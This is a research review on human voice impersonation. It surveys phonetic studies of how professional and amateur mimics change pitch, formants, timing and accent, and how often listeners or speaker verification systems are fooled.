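Some people are clearly better imitators than others, but most of the evidence concerns accents and single speech sounds. *Individual Differences in Accent Imitation* (Myers, Olson and Scapetis-Tycer, 2024), the largest of these experiments, recorded 92 native English speakers in and around the University of Connecticut, including six professional actors and ten drama students. Participants imitated a man from Yorkshire, a woman from Edinburgh and a woman from the Eastern Cape in South Africa. They heard each speaker read a whole story, then repeated phrases from it one at a time.

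More than a thousand Americans rated the imitations online. Each heard 50 people attempt the same phrase and rated how close each accent was to the original, from 1 to 7. The imitators' average ratings ranged from 1.94 to 4.99, so even the best imitator, in a group that included trained actors, was well short of a 7.

Three characteristics of the imitators predicted higher ratings:

- how fast they could repeat syllables such as "pataka"
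- how well they could hear differences in melody, tuning, rhythm and tempo
- how open to experience they were, according to a personality questionnaire

Each effect was small. An imitator who scored one standard deviation above average on one of these measures tended to be rated about 0.12 or 0.13 points higher. Someone that far above average on all three would gain about 0.4 points, compared with a gap of 3 points between the best and worst imitators. Once the model included these measures, knowing whether someone played an instrument, sang or spoke a second language did not improve its predictions. Imitators were also rated slightly higher on accents they found easier and speakers they considered competent.

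These differences amount to talent only if they last. Myers and colleagues point out that few imitation studies test the same people twice, so a high score could partly reflect an unusually good day. An earlier study they cite did retest people and found fairly stable differences, but it measured how much people's speech drifts towards another speaker's when they haven't been asked to imitate it.

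Schertz (2025), in *Individual uniformity in phonetic imitation*, tested whether people who are good at imitating one thing are also good at imitating another. The speakers heard words with an altered second formant in the vowels, or with an altered delay before the vocal folds start to vibrate in the consonants p, t and k. They simply repeated the words in one task and deliberately imitated them in the other.

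Schertz found that when people imitated deliberately, those who came closer on consonants also tended to come closer on vowels. This link disappeared when people just repeated the words, though those who shifted one consonant more still tended to shift other consonants more. How closely people imitated in one task only weakly predicted how closely they did in the other. People who were better at hearing the differences were also better at deliberate imitation. These results support the idea of a general skill, but one that applies mainly when people are trying to imitate, as an impersonator does.

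Copying an accent is different from copying an individual's voice. Myers and colleagues told their raters to ignore other qualities of the voice, so a woman could get top marks for imitating the Yorkshireman while sounding nothing like him. Millions of people share an accent, and most of them would fail a voice verification check against one another. Schertz notes that people may attend to different features of the same recording depending on whether they are told to imitate the voice or the accent. Someone who is good at hearing and producing speech sounds might be better at both, but these studies did not test that.

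The MRI experiment by Belyk and colleagues is more relevant to impersonation because it measured control over the vocal tract, but its speakers imitated altered versions of their own voices. None of these three studies tested how well people can imitate a particular stranger.

### The average amateur or the best of many

The kind of attacker to assume depends on whether the attacker can choose whom to imitate. Someone who wants to impersonate a particular customer has no choice of target, and most people who try will not happen to sound like that customer, so the average amateur is the better model. For the old systems, the closest figures to this case are the failures against intermediate and distant YOHO voices and the 17% that Elenius's speakers reached after practice.

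An attacker who can choose among many impersonators or many targets is closer to the best of many. If a share *p* of candidates is good enough, the chance of finding at least one among *n* randomly chosen people is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Six in 176 is 3.4%. At that rate, a group of 20 people has an even chance of including somebody who is good enough. The share is probably lower for a single fixed target, because Panjwani and Prakash had a whole population of targets that a candidate might match.

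It is less clear that anyone would bother to imitate a voice to get past a verification system. Panjwani and Prakash found that their best mimics already scored lower than automated attacks in 2014. They still considered mimics a serious threat because attacks that use human speech are harder to detect. In 2007, Blomberg knew of no case in which somebody had actually got past a verification system by imitation.

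Relatives may want to get into a particular person's account and may also sound like that person, so they wouldn't need to search for a match. Blomberg lists family members and twins among the possible impostors, along with people who know a password or have recordings of the target.

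## What do professional impersonators change, and what stays their own?

Professional impersonators have practised for years and mostly imitate people they already do well, so they should show how much a trained voice can change. Phoneticians have mostly studied one impersonator at a time, imitating one or a few targets. The most informative studies compare three recordings of the same words, spoken by the target, by the impersonator imitating the target, and by the impersonator in their natural voice. The third recording shows how much of the resemblance exists without imitation.

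Endres, Bambach and Flösser (1971) used this approach with two well-known German professional impersonators, who imitated five politicians, writers and actors. *Spectrographic Analysis of Interspeaker and Intraspeaker Variabilities of Professional Mimicry* (Hall, 1975) reports that the impersonators listened to about 25 seconds of each target and then immediately repeated the text in both their own voice and the imitated one, though not always word for word. The researchers compared spectrograms, which show how much energy speech has at each frequency over time. *A topological definition of voice mimickers* (De Dominicis, 2022) reports that the impersonators moved their pitch and formants towards the targets but did not get close. The formants differed most at higher frequencies. Yet none of the ten listeners could pick out an impersonator's own voice, and none immediately realised they were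 hearing an imitation.

Hall tried to repeat this with the professional impersonator Rich Little, whose six targets included Richard Nixon and John Wayne. Hall sent the celebrities a tape of Little's imitation and asked them to record the same message. Most refused, so Hall used interviews and television appearances instead. On the spectrograms, Little's imitations differed clearly from the celebrities' voices at all frequencies. Overall, they did not differ significantly from his own voice, although the higher frequencies often changed. The comparison was biased towards this result, because Little spoke the same message in his own voice and in the imitations, while the celebrities were saying something else.

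### Pitch

Several of the later case studies come from Zetterholm, then a phonetician at Lund University. *Impersonation* (Zetterholm, 1997) measures Göran Gabrielsson's imitation of the Swedish politician Carl Bildt. *Impersonation* (Zetterholm, 2001) and *Intonation Pattern and Duration Differences in Imitated Speech* cover Anders Mårtensson's imitation of Sten Broman, a 1970s television personality. *A comparison between human perception and a speaker verification system score* (Zetterholm, Blomberg and Elenius, 2004) measures the professional who practised saying four digits in the voices of two strangers. The table gives average F0 in hertz, and the digit rows show the professional's attempts after the last round of practice.

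| Target and text | Target | Imitation | Impersonator's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bildt, interview | 132 | 134 | 128 |
| Bildt, political speech | 168 | 177 | 150 |
| Broman, first text | 174 | 204 | 112 |
| Broman, second text | 176 | 186 | 121 |
| Closest stranger, digits | 119 | 116 | 126 |
| Median stranger, digits | 104 | 112 | 114 |

The impersonators always shifted their pitch toward the target's, and in five of the six rows they overshot it. Mårtensson overshot Broman's pitch by 30 Hz in the first text, perhaps because he also exaggerated the tension in Broman's voice, and tension tends to raise pitch. De Dominicis describes an impersonator of Charles de Gaulle who exaggerated both de Gaulle's average pitch and his pitch range.

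Professionals can also change how much their pitch varies. The digit speaker's F0 had a standard deviation of 31 to 35 Hz in his own voice, compared with about 10 Hz for the two strangers. In his imitations after practice, it fell to between 6 and 12 Hz. Eriksson and Wretling (1997), whose results De Dominicis summarises, found that a professional imitating three Swedish public figures closely matched the average and variation of their F0.

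Not every professional does this reliably. *Formanttien, perustaajuuden ja spektrin kaltevuuden muutokset imitoinnissa* (Leskelä, 2011), a Finnish study of changes in formants, pitch and spectral slope during imitation, tested a man with a repertoire of more than 120 voices. He listened to 11 politicians, opera singers and radio announcers and then imitated them. His average F0 moved towards the target's in only five of the 11 imitations, and the remaining differences ranged from 0 to 39%. He may have started close to some targets, with little room to improve, but that can't explain a difference as large as 39%.

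### Formants

Zetterholm's measurements of 39 stressed vowels in the Bildt interview show how far Gabrielsson moved his formants. The first three columns of figures are averages over all the vowels. The last two give the average size of the difference between each vowel and Bildt's version of it, whether higher or lower. All values are in hertz, rounded to the nearest 10.

| Formant | Bildt | Imitation | Own voice | Difference from Bildt, own voice | Difference from Bildt, imitation |
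|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 480 | 490 | 510 | 60 | 50 |
| Second | 1,470 | 1,520 | 1,600 | 170 | 160 |
| Third | 2,460 | 2,600 | 2,640 | 180 | 140 |

Gabrielsson lowered his formants overall toward Bildt's, and for the second formant he closed more than half of the gap between their averages. But his individual vowels hardly got closer, because he lowered some too much and moved others the wrong way. His third formant stayed much closer to his natural voice than to Bildt's. Zetterholm concludes that the imitation was acoustically closer to Bildt than to Gabrielsson's natural voice. The averages for the first two formants support this, but the average for the third does not.

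Gabrielsson did better with the hiss of *s*. The lower edge of the noise was at about 3,000 Hz for Bildt, 3,620 Hz for Gabrielsson's own voice and 3,250 Hz for the imitation, averaged over the ten examples in the interview. The imitation therefore moved about 60% of the way from his own voice to Bildt's. Zetterholm doubts that he knew how he was doing it.

De Dominicis's measurements of the Italian impersonator Max Tortora show how much can depend on one vowel. When Tortora imitated the actor Alberto Sordi, he moved the first two formants of *u* from 174 and 954 Hz to 377 and 1,222 Hz, very near Sordi's 385 and 1,280 Hz. On average, his other four vowels got no closer in the second formant than a few hertz, and they moved away in the first. When he imitated the singer Franco Califano, all three measured vowels ended up further from Califano in the second formant or the first, or both:

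| Vowel (first / second formant, Hz) | Califano | Imitation | Tortora's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* | 422 / 1,947 | 372 / 1,624 | 419 / 1,699 |
| *a* | 689 / 1,305 | 631 / 1,619 | 614 / 1,429 |
| *o* | 341 / 1,281 | 619 / 1,022 | 524 / 1,032 |

De Dominicis nevertheless classes Tortora and Califano as "fully compatible" voices. The method compares the shapes that the vowels form on a chart of the first two formants, then averages the imitation's distance from the target with its distance from the impersonator's own voice. Tortora's imitation of Califano was very close to his own voice, which lowered the average and made the match look better. The analysis used only one example of each vowel, taken from radio broadcasts, so his success with Sordi and his failure with Califano are weak evidence of his general ability.

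Other studies disagree about formants too. Eriksson and Wretling found that their impersonator's vowels usually, but not always, moved closer to the target's. De Dominicis mentions two Finnish impersonators who adapted their F0 to eight public figures but only occasionally adapted their formants. By contrast, in 2008 Kitamura studied a Japanese professional who shifted his vowel formants by as much as 68% from his natural voice, making them similar to the target's. Leskelä's impersonator moved many formants towards the target's in most samples, but the third formant was still up to 45% away.

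### Voice quality

Two people speaking at the same pitch can still differ in how creaky, breathy or tense they sound. Zetterholm heard Gabrielsson make his sonorous voice thinner to resemble Bildt's, and tenser for the political speech. But the measured spectral slope, which describes how energy falls off at higher frequencies, hardly differed between the recordings, and the small irregularities from one vocal fold vibration to the next hardly differed either.

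Leskelä found that the professional's spectral slope, a measure of voice quality, changed in nearly all of the 11 imitations. It moved towards the target in only five of them, about as often as it moved away.

*Professional Mimicry*, a 2026 conference abstract by Sundberg and Mohlin, examines the vocal folds more directly. Mohlin, an actor who specialises in mimicry, repeated the words of seven well-known people both in her conversational voice and in imitation of them, and also held vowels in the imitated voices. The researchers used inverse filtering, which removes the estimated effect of the vocal tract from a recording and leaves the sound the vocal folds produced. They focused mainly on the closed quotient, the share of each vibration for which the folds stay closed. It tends to be high in pressed voices and low in breathy ones.

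Mohlin varied her closed quotient over an extremely wide range, regardless of pitch. Overall, her imitations were closer to the targets than her normal voice was in at least some of the features measured. These results are preliminary and describe one exceptional speaker, who is also an author of the work. The targets' recordings contained ordinary speech rather than held vowels, so the closed quotient mainly shows how flexible Mohlin's voice is, not how accurately she matched anyone.

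*Glottal and vocal tract characteristics of voice impersonators* found similar flexibility in three impersonators. Each produced nine voices while electrodes recorded vocal fold contact. All three changed their vocal fold timing, F0, speech rate and vowel formants.

### Timing

Eriksson and Wretling's impersonator matched his targets' overall speaking rate very closely but kept his own rhythm. His word lengths when imitating correlated better with those in his natural readings than with the targets', and the lengths of individual sounds hardly moved towards the targets'. The two researchers confirmed this in 1998 with a more detailed analysis of the same recordings and concluded that the timing of individual sounds is the least flexible part of speech. In a later study, which De Dominicis also cites, Mejvaldová likewise concluded that timing is harder to imitate than pitch.

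Speakers can choose to talk faster, but it is much harder to shorten one particular vowel relative to the rest of a word, especially while concentrating on several other features. Bildt, for example, clips the ends of many phrases. The last syllable of *unionen* ("the union") lasted 80 milliseconds (ms) when he said it, 200 ms in Gabrielsson's own voice and 150 ms in the imitation. Across the nine final syllables that Zetterholm measured, the imitation differed from Bildt by an average of 77 ms and from Gabrielsson's natural reading by only 32 ms.

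The recordings of Mårtensson seem to contradict this. Zetterholm found that Mårtensson's word durations while imitating Broman were no closer to his own natural pattern than to Broman's, and concluded that he had changed his timing. To check that this wasn't ordinary variation, Zetterholm had another man read the text four times over two days, and his word durations followed almost the same pattern each time.

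But Mårtensson's change in timing took him further from Broman, who was known for speaking fast. Broman took 11.9 seconds over the passage, while Mårtensson took 12.4 seconds in his own voice and 13.6 seconds when imitating Broman. In four of the six places where the word *jag* ("I") occurred, Mårtensson's imitation made it longer than Broman did or than he normally did himself. The two case studies have different results on whether a professional can abandon his own timing, but neither shows one accurately adopting the target's.

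### Accent and characteristic words

The professionals had some of their clearest successes with accent. The pitch of *komponerar* ("compose") peaks before the stressed vowel begins in Mårtensson's own dialect, but afterwards in Broman's southern Swedish. Averaged over five examples, the peak came 25 ms before the start of the vowel in Mårtensson's natural voice, 54 ms after it in Broman's voice and 64 ms after it in Mårtensson's imitation of Broman. Mårtensson got this right every time, perhaps because the melody follows a rule of the dialect, which he could apply to every word of the same type.

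Gabrielsson and Mårtensson also replaced their usual *r*, made with the tip of the tongue, with their targets' *r*, made at the back of the mouth. Gabrielsson overdid it, making the *r* in *bromsa* ("to brake") longer than Bildt's.

An impersonator can change accent and leave part of a word almost unchanged. *F-pattern Analysis of Professional Imitations of "hallå" in three Swedish Dialects* (Clermont and Zetterholm, 2006) compares a professional's normal "hello" with the same speaker's versions in the dialects of Gothenburg, Stockholm and Skania. The first two formants hardly differed between versions from the opening *a* until nearly the end of the *l*, and most of the differences came in the final vowel. There were two recordings of each version, so this only hints at where an impersonator's own voice might remain.

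Impersonators on stage also use catchphrases and familiar topics to help the audience recognize the person. Zetterholm (2001), in *Voice imitation*, tried to separate the effect of these cues from that of the voice itself. The impersonator Gabrielsson had written scripts advertising a telephone answering service and recorded them in the voices of 12 well-known Swedes. Each script contained the service's name, the neutral word *mobilsvar*. His average pitch (F0) ranged from 97 to 255 Hz across the imitations, compared with 118 Hz in his own voice. Twenty listeners, who knew whom he was imitating, graded the single word and then the whole recording from 1 to 5.

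The average grade was 3.3 for the single word and 3.4 for the whole recording, and nine of the 12 voices got a higher grade for the whole recording. The script made a large difference only for the television character Kurt Olsson, whose grade rose from 3.3 to 4.2. Even that rise may be due to his fast speech and intonation, which a single word can't fully convey. Because the listeners already knew who was being imitated, the grades measure how much catchphrases improve an imitation, but not how much they help somebody recognise an unnamed target.

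### How a caricature can convince

Zetterholm sorts the features of an imitation into bull's-eyes, overshoots and undershoots. In Gabrielsson's imitation of Bildt, the overall rhythm and choice of stressed words were bull's-eyes, the *r* was an overshoot and the clipped phrase endings were an undershoot. Gabrielsson even exaggerated features he didn't need to change. At the beginning of words, his *b* and *d* lasted an average of 106 ms in the imitation, compared with 62 ms in his own speech and 56 ms in Bildt's.

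Such exaggeration is often deliberate. Mårtensson told a seminar in Lund that he starts by thinking of the target as a caricature and isn't always trying to make an exact copy. Zetterholm argues in the doctoral thesis *Voice Imitation* (2003) that an imitation can succeed as a whole if it captures the more critical features, even when others are wrong. A listener who expects Bildt and hears his distinctive *r* and sudden changes of pace may not notice that the ends of the impersonator's phrases are too long.

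This explanation requires some features to matter more than others. Zetterholm compared three impersonators imitating the same targets to find out whether they agreed on which ones. Across the thesis, the aspects that stood out were pitch, voice quality, dialect, prosody and speaking style. *A comparative survey of phonetic features of two impersonators* (Zetterholm, 2002) also concludes that impersonators have to capture many features, but that some seem to matter more for recognition. Those five aspects cover most of what makes a voice distinctive, so two impersonators who agree on them could still exaggerate different vowels or consonants.

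### Imitating from memory or after listening

If exaggeration helps listeners recognise the target, a more accurate imitation might be less effective. López and colleagues (2013) tested this with professional impersonators, using public figures as targets. *Dynamic trajectories in the vocal space* (Caballero Rosas, 2024) describes and extends their experiment. The impersonators first imitated a target from memory, which the researchers called a caricature. They then listened to a recording of the target and tried to match it, producing a replica.

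Listeners rated the replicas as more similar to the target's voice, but they more often identified the caricatures as the target. Similarity ratings depended mainly on acoustic features of the vocal folds, such as F0 and its variability, while identification depended mainly on those of the vocal tract, particularly the spacing of the higher formants. López and colleagues suggest that impersonators working from memory emphasise what identifies a speaker, while those who have just heard a recording concentrate on matching its pitch.

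The comparison has a weakness as a measure of how well people can deceive. A cartoon of a politician may bring the right person to mind faster than a mediocre photograph, but nobody mistakes it for the politician. An imitation can likewise evoke a person without passing as genuine, and passing as genuine matters more to an attacker.

In a study by Caballero Rosas, five male professionals imitated ten men prominent in Uruguay, including the politician José Mujica and the footballer Luis Suárez. They read out a sentence that the target had said, first from memory of his voice and then after hearing the original. Online, 558 listeners saw the target's name and picture, heard genuine clips and imitations, and rated how sure they were that the voice was his, from 1 (certainly not) to 100 (certainly).

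Genuine clips received an average of 80, replicas 12 and caricatures 11. Listening to the target first made almost no difference to the imitations' scores or their acoustics. Caballero Rosas compared the combinations of F0 and formant spacing over time in each imitation and the original, using a divergence that is 0 for identical patterns and at most 1 bit. It averaged 0.462 bits for replicas and 0.469 bits for caricatures.

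Individual pairs differed more than these averages suggest. Listeners usually gave the higher rating to whichever was acoustically closer to the target, the impersonator's replica or his caricature. Differences in acoustic distance accounted for about 42% of the variation in how much listeners preferred one to the other. Accuracy did help, though López and colleagues' results alone might suggest otherwise.

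Caricatures might still have a small advantage, but the evidence is inconsistent. The statistical model estimates that listeners would rate a caricature 3.4 points higher than a replica at the same acoustic distance from the target. Since the two kinds of imitation were almost equally far from the targets, caricatures should then have scored nearly 3 points higher overall, but replicas actually scored about 1 point higher. Caballero Rosas also cautions that the effect needs replication. The impersonators always performed the replicas after the caricatures, so they had more practice with the sentence by then.

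### How far the case studies generalise

Most of these results come from one impersonator, and often from that person's best work. Zetterholm analysed the imitation of Bildt because it was the most successful of three, and the Uruguayan professionals chose their own targets. Such studies are good evidence that a trained speaker can make a particular change, such as raising their average pitch from 112 to 204 Hz, but poor evidence of how often professionals manage it.

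The design may also hide some of their skill. Impersonators usually write their own material, but researchers need them to repeat the target's exact words. Gabrielsson memorised the Bildt texts, which Zetterholm thinks may have reduced the variation in his pitch. He also seems to have picked up some of Bildt's rhythm and stress when reading the texts in his own voice. That would make the imitation look like a smaller change than it was.

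Bin Amin, Marziliano and German (2012), in *Nine Voices, One Artist*, attribute the disagreement over formants to differences in the impersonators' skills, targets and languages. Their subject, a professional voice-over artist, produced nine voices with average F0s from 132 to 260 Hz. Because the voices were for invented characters, she could choose ones that suited her, and there were no target voices against which to judge her accuracy.

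Close acoustic matches look less likely when more speakers are compared. Caballero Rosas describes a 2023 study in which Stevenage and colleagues compared public figures with their impersonators and with control speakers. The impersonators were not systematically closer to the targets than the controls were across a set of measurements that included F0, its variability, the fourth formant and irregularities in the voice. Such averages can miss a distinctive *r* or a sudden increase in speaking rate, which may be what the impersonator worked on hardest.

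The case studies don't identify a feature that examiners could rely on to detect every impersonator. The German experiment suggests looking for mismatches at higher frequencies. But in the imitations of "hallå", the third and fourth formants varied considerably, and the impersonator's own pattern was steadiest in the first two.

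## When do listeners take an impersonator for the real person?

A professional impersonator can fail to match a target's formants and timing and still convince people, so acoustic measurements alone can't show when listeners will fall for an imitation. In listening experiments, impersonators have deceived anywhere from almost none of the listeners to all of them. Part of this variation comes from the listeners' task rather than the impersonators' skill.

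### Line-ups with and without the real voice

The most alarming result comes from Schlichting and Sullivan (1997), in *The imitated voice*. They took a professional's imitation of Carl Bildt and used it in a series of voice line-ups, along with eight other voices. These were open tests, meaning that the voice the listeners were looking for might not be there. Four groups of listeners took part:

- The first group looked for Bildt from memory alone.
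- The second looked for Bildt after hearing a recording of him.
- The third heard the imitation and looked for that voice.
- The fourth heard the impersonator's natural voice and looked for that.

When Bildt and the imitation were both present, listeners could tell them apart. In the worst case, however, the imitation led to 100% misidentification.

These findings are compatible because listeners tend to pick the closest match in a line-up. Suppose a listener looking for Bildt would rate his real voice 9 out of 10 for resemblance, the imitation 7 and every other voice 2 or 3. The listener would pick Bildt if both voices were present and the imitation if Bildt were absent, even though the imitation sounds no more like him than before. The worst case was presumably a line-up with only one of the two voices. If so, the 100% depends on the other voices as well as on the impersonator, because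 a natural soundalike among them might have drawn some of the choices.

A real line-up could easily have the same gap. If somebody imitates a man's voice while committing a crime and the police suspect that man, they will put him in the line-up. The line-up then contains no imitation, and his voice may well be the closest match to the one the witness heard.

### Politics and cake

The text in the 1997 experiment was a political speech that Bildt, a former prime minister, had given in 1993. Listeners may have accepted the imitation partly because they expected him to talk about politics. To test this, Swedish researchers used two imitations of Bildt by the same professional impersonator, who gave the speech in one and explained how to bake a cake in the other.

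In *Who knows Carl Bildt?*, Zetterholm, Sullivan and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 254 Swedish listeners from several experiments with these recordings. The listeners had first heard either the political speech (130 people) or the cake recipe (124). Each then heard 54 clips, nine from each of six men, and answered "yes" whenever they recognised the voice from the first recording. The six men were Bildt, the impersonator in his natural voice and four others (foils), all speaking the words of the political speech.

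The right answer to Bildt's clips was "no", because the listeners had heard his impersonator, not him. The researchers still counted a "yes" as a hit, since they wanted to know how well the imitation had worked, so a high d-prime here means that the imitation deceived the listeners. The last three columns of the table show what share of each group's "yes" answers went to three of the six voices. With pure guessing, each voice would have received about 17%.

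| Listeners | Imitation they heard | d-prime for Bildt | Bildt | Fourth foil | Impersonator's own voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew Bildt's voice | Speech | 2.66 | 75% | 7% | 5% |
| Knew Bildt's voice | Cake recipe | 1.79 | 54% | 23% | 5% |
| Did not know it | Speech | 1.18 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Did not know it | Cake recipe | 0.85 | 37% | 34% | 7% |

People who said they knew Bildt's voice were more likely to be fooled by the imitation, even though familiarity usually helps listeners identify a speaker. *A bidialectal experiment on voice identification* (Sjostrom, Eriksson and colleagues, 2008) cites research in which listeners correctly identified 98% of speakers they knew and only 33% of those they didn't. But recognising a genuine voice is a different task from rejecting a false one. A listener who hears the imitation and thinks "that's Carl Bildt" can afterwards listen for the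 voice they remember from television, while someone who has never heard of him has to remember the sound of the imitation.

The people who didn't know Bildt rarely said "yes" to the impersonator's natural voice, as they should have if they had recognized him in the imitation. Their lower d-primes therefore don't show that they detected the imitation. Many of them instead picked the fourth foil, an uninvolved man who got nearly as many "yes" answers as Bildt from those who had heard the cake recipe. In *Imitation, Line-up selection and Semantics*, Eriksson, Kügler and colleagues (2003) asked why listeners chose this man more often than the impersonator, and planned to look for the answer in the acoustics of his voice.

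The speech produced a clearly higher d-prime than the recipe among listeners who knew Bildt, but the difference was not statistically significant among those who didn't. Zetterholm and colleagues attribute this to expectation, since only people who know who Bildt is can find it odd to hear him talk about baking. That explanation is sensible, but only 46 listeners didn't know him, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in that group. The researchers also tested directly whether the topic mattered more to one group than to the other and found no significant difference.

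The recordings also differed in more than topic. Listeners who were played the speech heard the same words again in the line-up, which makes it easier to compare pronunciations, while the others had to match voices across different texts. And the impersonator had no recording of Bildt talking about baking to copy, so his imitation on that topic may have been worse.

The researchers first suspected that a listener's age or home region mattered. In the early experiments, the topic made more difference to young adults in northern Sweden than to older adults in the south. In a follow-up in three regions, region had little influence, but teenagers and adults responded differently in two of them. The teenagers had been small children when Bildt was prime minister, so they might have responded differently because they didn't know him, not because of their age itself.

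Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Detection of imitated voices, who are reliable earwitnesses?*, Eriksson, Sullivan and colleagues found that older listeners were less convinced by the imitations, especially the cake recipe, whereas people who knew Bildt were more convinced by both. The listeners' dialect, gender and hearing status made no significant difference. Older listeners may have noticed something wrong with the imitations, or they may have remembered them badly. Either would lower d-prime, and this design can't tell the two apart, so the result doesn't show that older people are harder to deceive.

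In *Identification of "imitated" voices*, the final report on the project, Sullivan ranks expectation as the most important factor and age as the second. Sullivan leaves open whether a perfect imitation could fool listeners who didn't expect the topic. This question may rarely arise outside the laboratory, because impersonators usually choose what they talk about.

### Twelve celebrities and three tasks

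The Bildt experiments tested only one target, so their results may depend heavily on one unusually good imitation. *The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) used 12 celebrities from stage, screen and politics, and six professionals who impersonated them. The study also paired each celebrity with another of the same sex and similar age and accent, who was not imitating anyone. The 54 listeners were university students who said they knew all 12 targets. The clips lasted 3 to 8 seconds, and the students could replay them as often as they liked.

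The students did three tasks. The last column of the table counts the impersonations that deceived listeners more often than not.

| Task | What listeners got | Impersonations that deceived most listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker or different? | Two clips, no name | 2 of 12 |
| Real or not? | One clip and the celebrity's name | 4 of 12 |
| Which is the celebrity? | Two clips and the celebrity's name | 1 of 12 |

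In all three tasks, the students did better than chance with the impersonators, but a listener fooled by four imitations in ten would also beat chance. They made significantly more mistakes with the impersonators than with the matched celebrities.

Some imitations were much better than others. The impersonation of one celebrity, labelled EH, deceived most listeners in every task. When they heard it next to the real EH, they usually picked the impersonator as the real one. Each task used a different clip, so the result didn't depend on a single good recording. López and colleagues, whose caricature experiment inspired this one, had also found two impersonators whom listeners mistook for their targets.

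The students did worst when they had only a single clip and a name, like somebody answering the telephone. With only 12 impersonations, the gap between two and four could easily be chance, but overall accuracy in the three tasks follows the same pattern. The pattern also fits the Swedish finding that people can tell an impersonator from the target when they hear both. However, the students had another advantage in the task with the fewest successful impersonations. It always came last, because it revealed that impersonators were involved, and by then the students had been through 72 trials and knew what to listen for.

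People tend to remember a voice's pitch as more extreme than it was, so Stevenage and colleagues suggest that an exaggerated imitation may match the memory well. This would help explain why a caricature can convince listeners, but the experiment did not test the idea.

The Uruguayan listeners were much harder to deceive, but they heard impersonators reading set sentences. Stevenage and colleagues chose clips they found compelling from the impersonators' own performances, which covered subjects that suited the celebrity. Those choices probably led to more successful deceptions, but the studies used different tasks and scales, so their results can't be compared directly.

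### Convincing without being close

Stevenage and colleagues also checked whether the impersonators were acoustically closer to the celebrities than the matched speakers were. They measured average pitch, variation in pitch, the fourth formant, hoarseness and two kinds of irregularity between one vocal fold vibration and the next. They put the differences on a common scale and added them up, so a lower total means a closer match. The impersonator was closer than the matched speaker for only five of the 12 celebrities. The matched speakers were significantly closer overall in average pitch.

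The next table shows the five celebrities whose impersonators deceived most listeners in at least one task.

| Celebrity | Where most listeners fell for it | Distance to impersonator | Distance to matched speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EH | All three tasks | 4.03 | 2.77 |
| RW | Same or different? | 11.66 | 5.94 |
| BC | Real or not? | 13.29 | 8.41 |
| BC2 | Real or not? | 6.19 | 6.44 |
| CC | Real or not? | 11.64 | 6.24 |

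In four of the five cases, a celebrity who was not imitating anybody was closer to the target than the impersonator who deceived people. The average distance from the target was 9.4 for these five impersonations and 7.4 for the other seven. So the more convincing impersonations were, if anything, further from their targets, though 12 impersonations are too few to establish a trend.

Acoustic accuracy may still matter despite this result. The researchers had picked the matched speakers for having a similar pitch and accent, which set the impersonators a high standard. They also compared averages over clips with different words, so they left out the first three formants. They didn't measure tempo, pauses or rhythm, where a listener might hear the target most clearly. In Uruguay, where the imitations used the target's own words, listeners tended to prefer the more accurate of two imitations.

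Listeners and software can also rank imitations differently. In the experiment with four spoken digits, Zetterholm and colleagues played 22 Swedes the closest target's digits, followed by two imitations, and asked which imitation was more similar. When the verification system gave the two imitations fairly similar scores, the listeners' choices were unrelated to which one the system had scored higher. Even for the pair with the largest difference in score, the estimated agreement was only 62%, compared with 50% by chance.

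The listeners said they had attended to the pronunciation of the last vowel, pitch level, rhythm, pauses and intonation. The system made no explicit use of prosody, and its scores rose mainly as the professional's second formant approached the target's. This was a demanding test, because one man produced all the imitations and most listeners found some of them hard to tell apart. Still, a good score from this kind of system is poor evidence that people would accept the imitation, and vice versa.

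### Three seconds of a voice learned that day

In most of these experiments, listeners only reported whether they knew the target, which might mean they had watched years of interviews or just a few news clips. Zaman (2025), in *Human-Imitated Speech Detection Using Acoustic Features Related to Auditory Perception*, tried to make all listeners equally familiar with the target by training them.

The voices belonged to ten politicians and celebrities, and professional mimics imitated them. Listeners first heard about a minute and a half of genuine speech from each of the ten, 15 minutes in all. They then had to name the speaker in 20 short clips and could continue only if they got at least 90% right. Two of the 22 recruits struggled to pass and withdrew. The remaining 20 averaged 95.75%.

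In the final test, they heard 100 three-second clips, half genuine and half imitated, and judged whether each was genuine. They had not heard any imitations during training. The average listener answered as follows, in rounded numbers:

| | Judged genuine | Judged imitated |
|---|---|---|
| 50 genuine clips | 40 | 10 |
| 50 imitated clips | 20 | 30 |

The overall accuracy was 70.1%. Treating an accepted genuine clip as a hit and an accepted imitation as a false alarm gives

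$$d' = z\left(\frac{40}{50}\right) - z\left(\frac{20}{50}\right) = 0.84 - (-0.25) = 1.09$$

In this experiment, unlike the Bildt one, a higher d-prime means listeners were better at detecting the imitations. They performed well above chance but still accepted two imitations in five.

They also rejected one genuine clip in five, and few people could reject real callers that often on the telephone. Under the usual assumptions behind d-prime, a listener with the same ability but more trust, who accepted 95% of genuine clips, would also accept about 71% of imitations. Zaman's listeners knew they were there to catch imitations. People who have no reason to suspect one will probably be more trusting, so the 40% could underestimate how often the same clips would succeed outside the laboratory.

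Other features of the experiment may have made the listeners' task harder than it would be in a real encounter. The collection covers English, Turkish, Hindi, Urdu, Dari and Pashto, and the listeners came from various countries. Many of them probably couldn't follow some of the clips, let alone notice a wrong accent or an unlikely choice of words. The language of a clip would also have narrowed down who was speaking in the 20-clip test, because the ten speakers were spread over six languages. A listener could therefore pass with a high score without knowing the voices well.

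Fifteen minutes of training is much less exposure than people have to a relative's voice. None of these experiments tested whether an impersonator could deceive the target's family or close friends. The Bildt results show that some familiarity can make people more willing to accept an imitation, but not that this remains true for people who know the voice very well. Someone who has heard the target tired, angry and half asleep should have a better idea of what the target never sounds like.

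The effect of clip length is similarly uncertain. A longer recording gives an impersonator more chances to make a mistake, and a three-second clip may not include any words the impersonator finds difficult. But neither Stevenage and colleagues nor Zaman compared short imitations with long ones. Listeners graded Gabrielsson's single words almost the same as his whole recordings, but they weren't trying to detect an impersonator.

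### Consequences for earwitnesses

When a witness says "I know that voice", that confidence needs more scrutiny if somebody may have been imitating the suspect, even though a court might reasonably give such a witness more weight than one who heard a stranger. Zetterholm and colleagues advise investigators and lawyers to ask how well the witness knew the voice and whether the speaker talked about something the witness would expect from that person. For instance, a witness who hears a threat about an old debt may think of the creditor before judging the voice.

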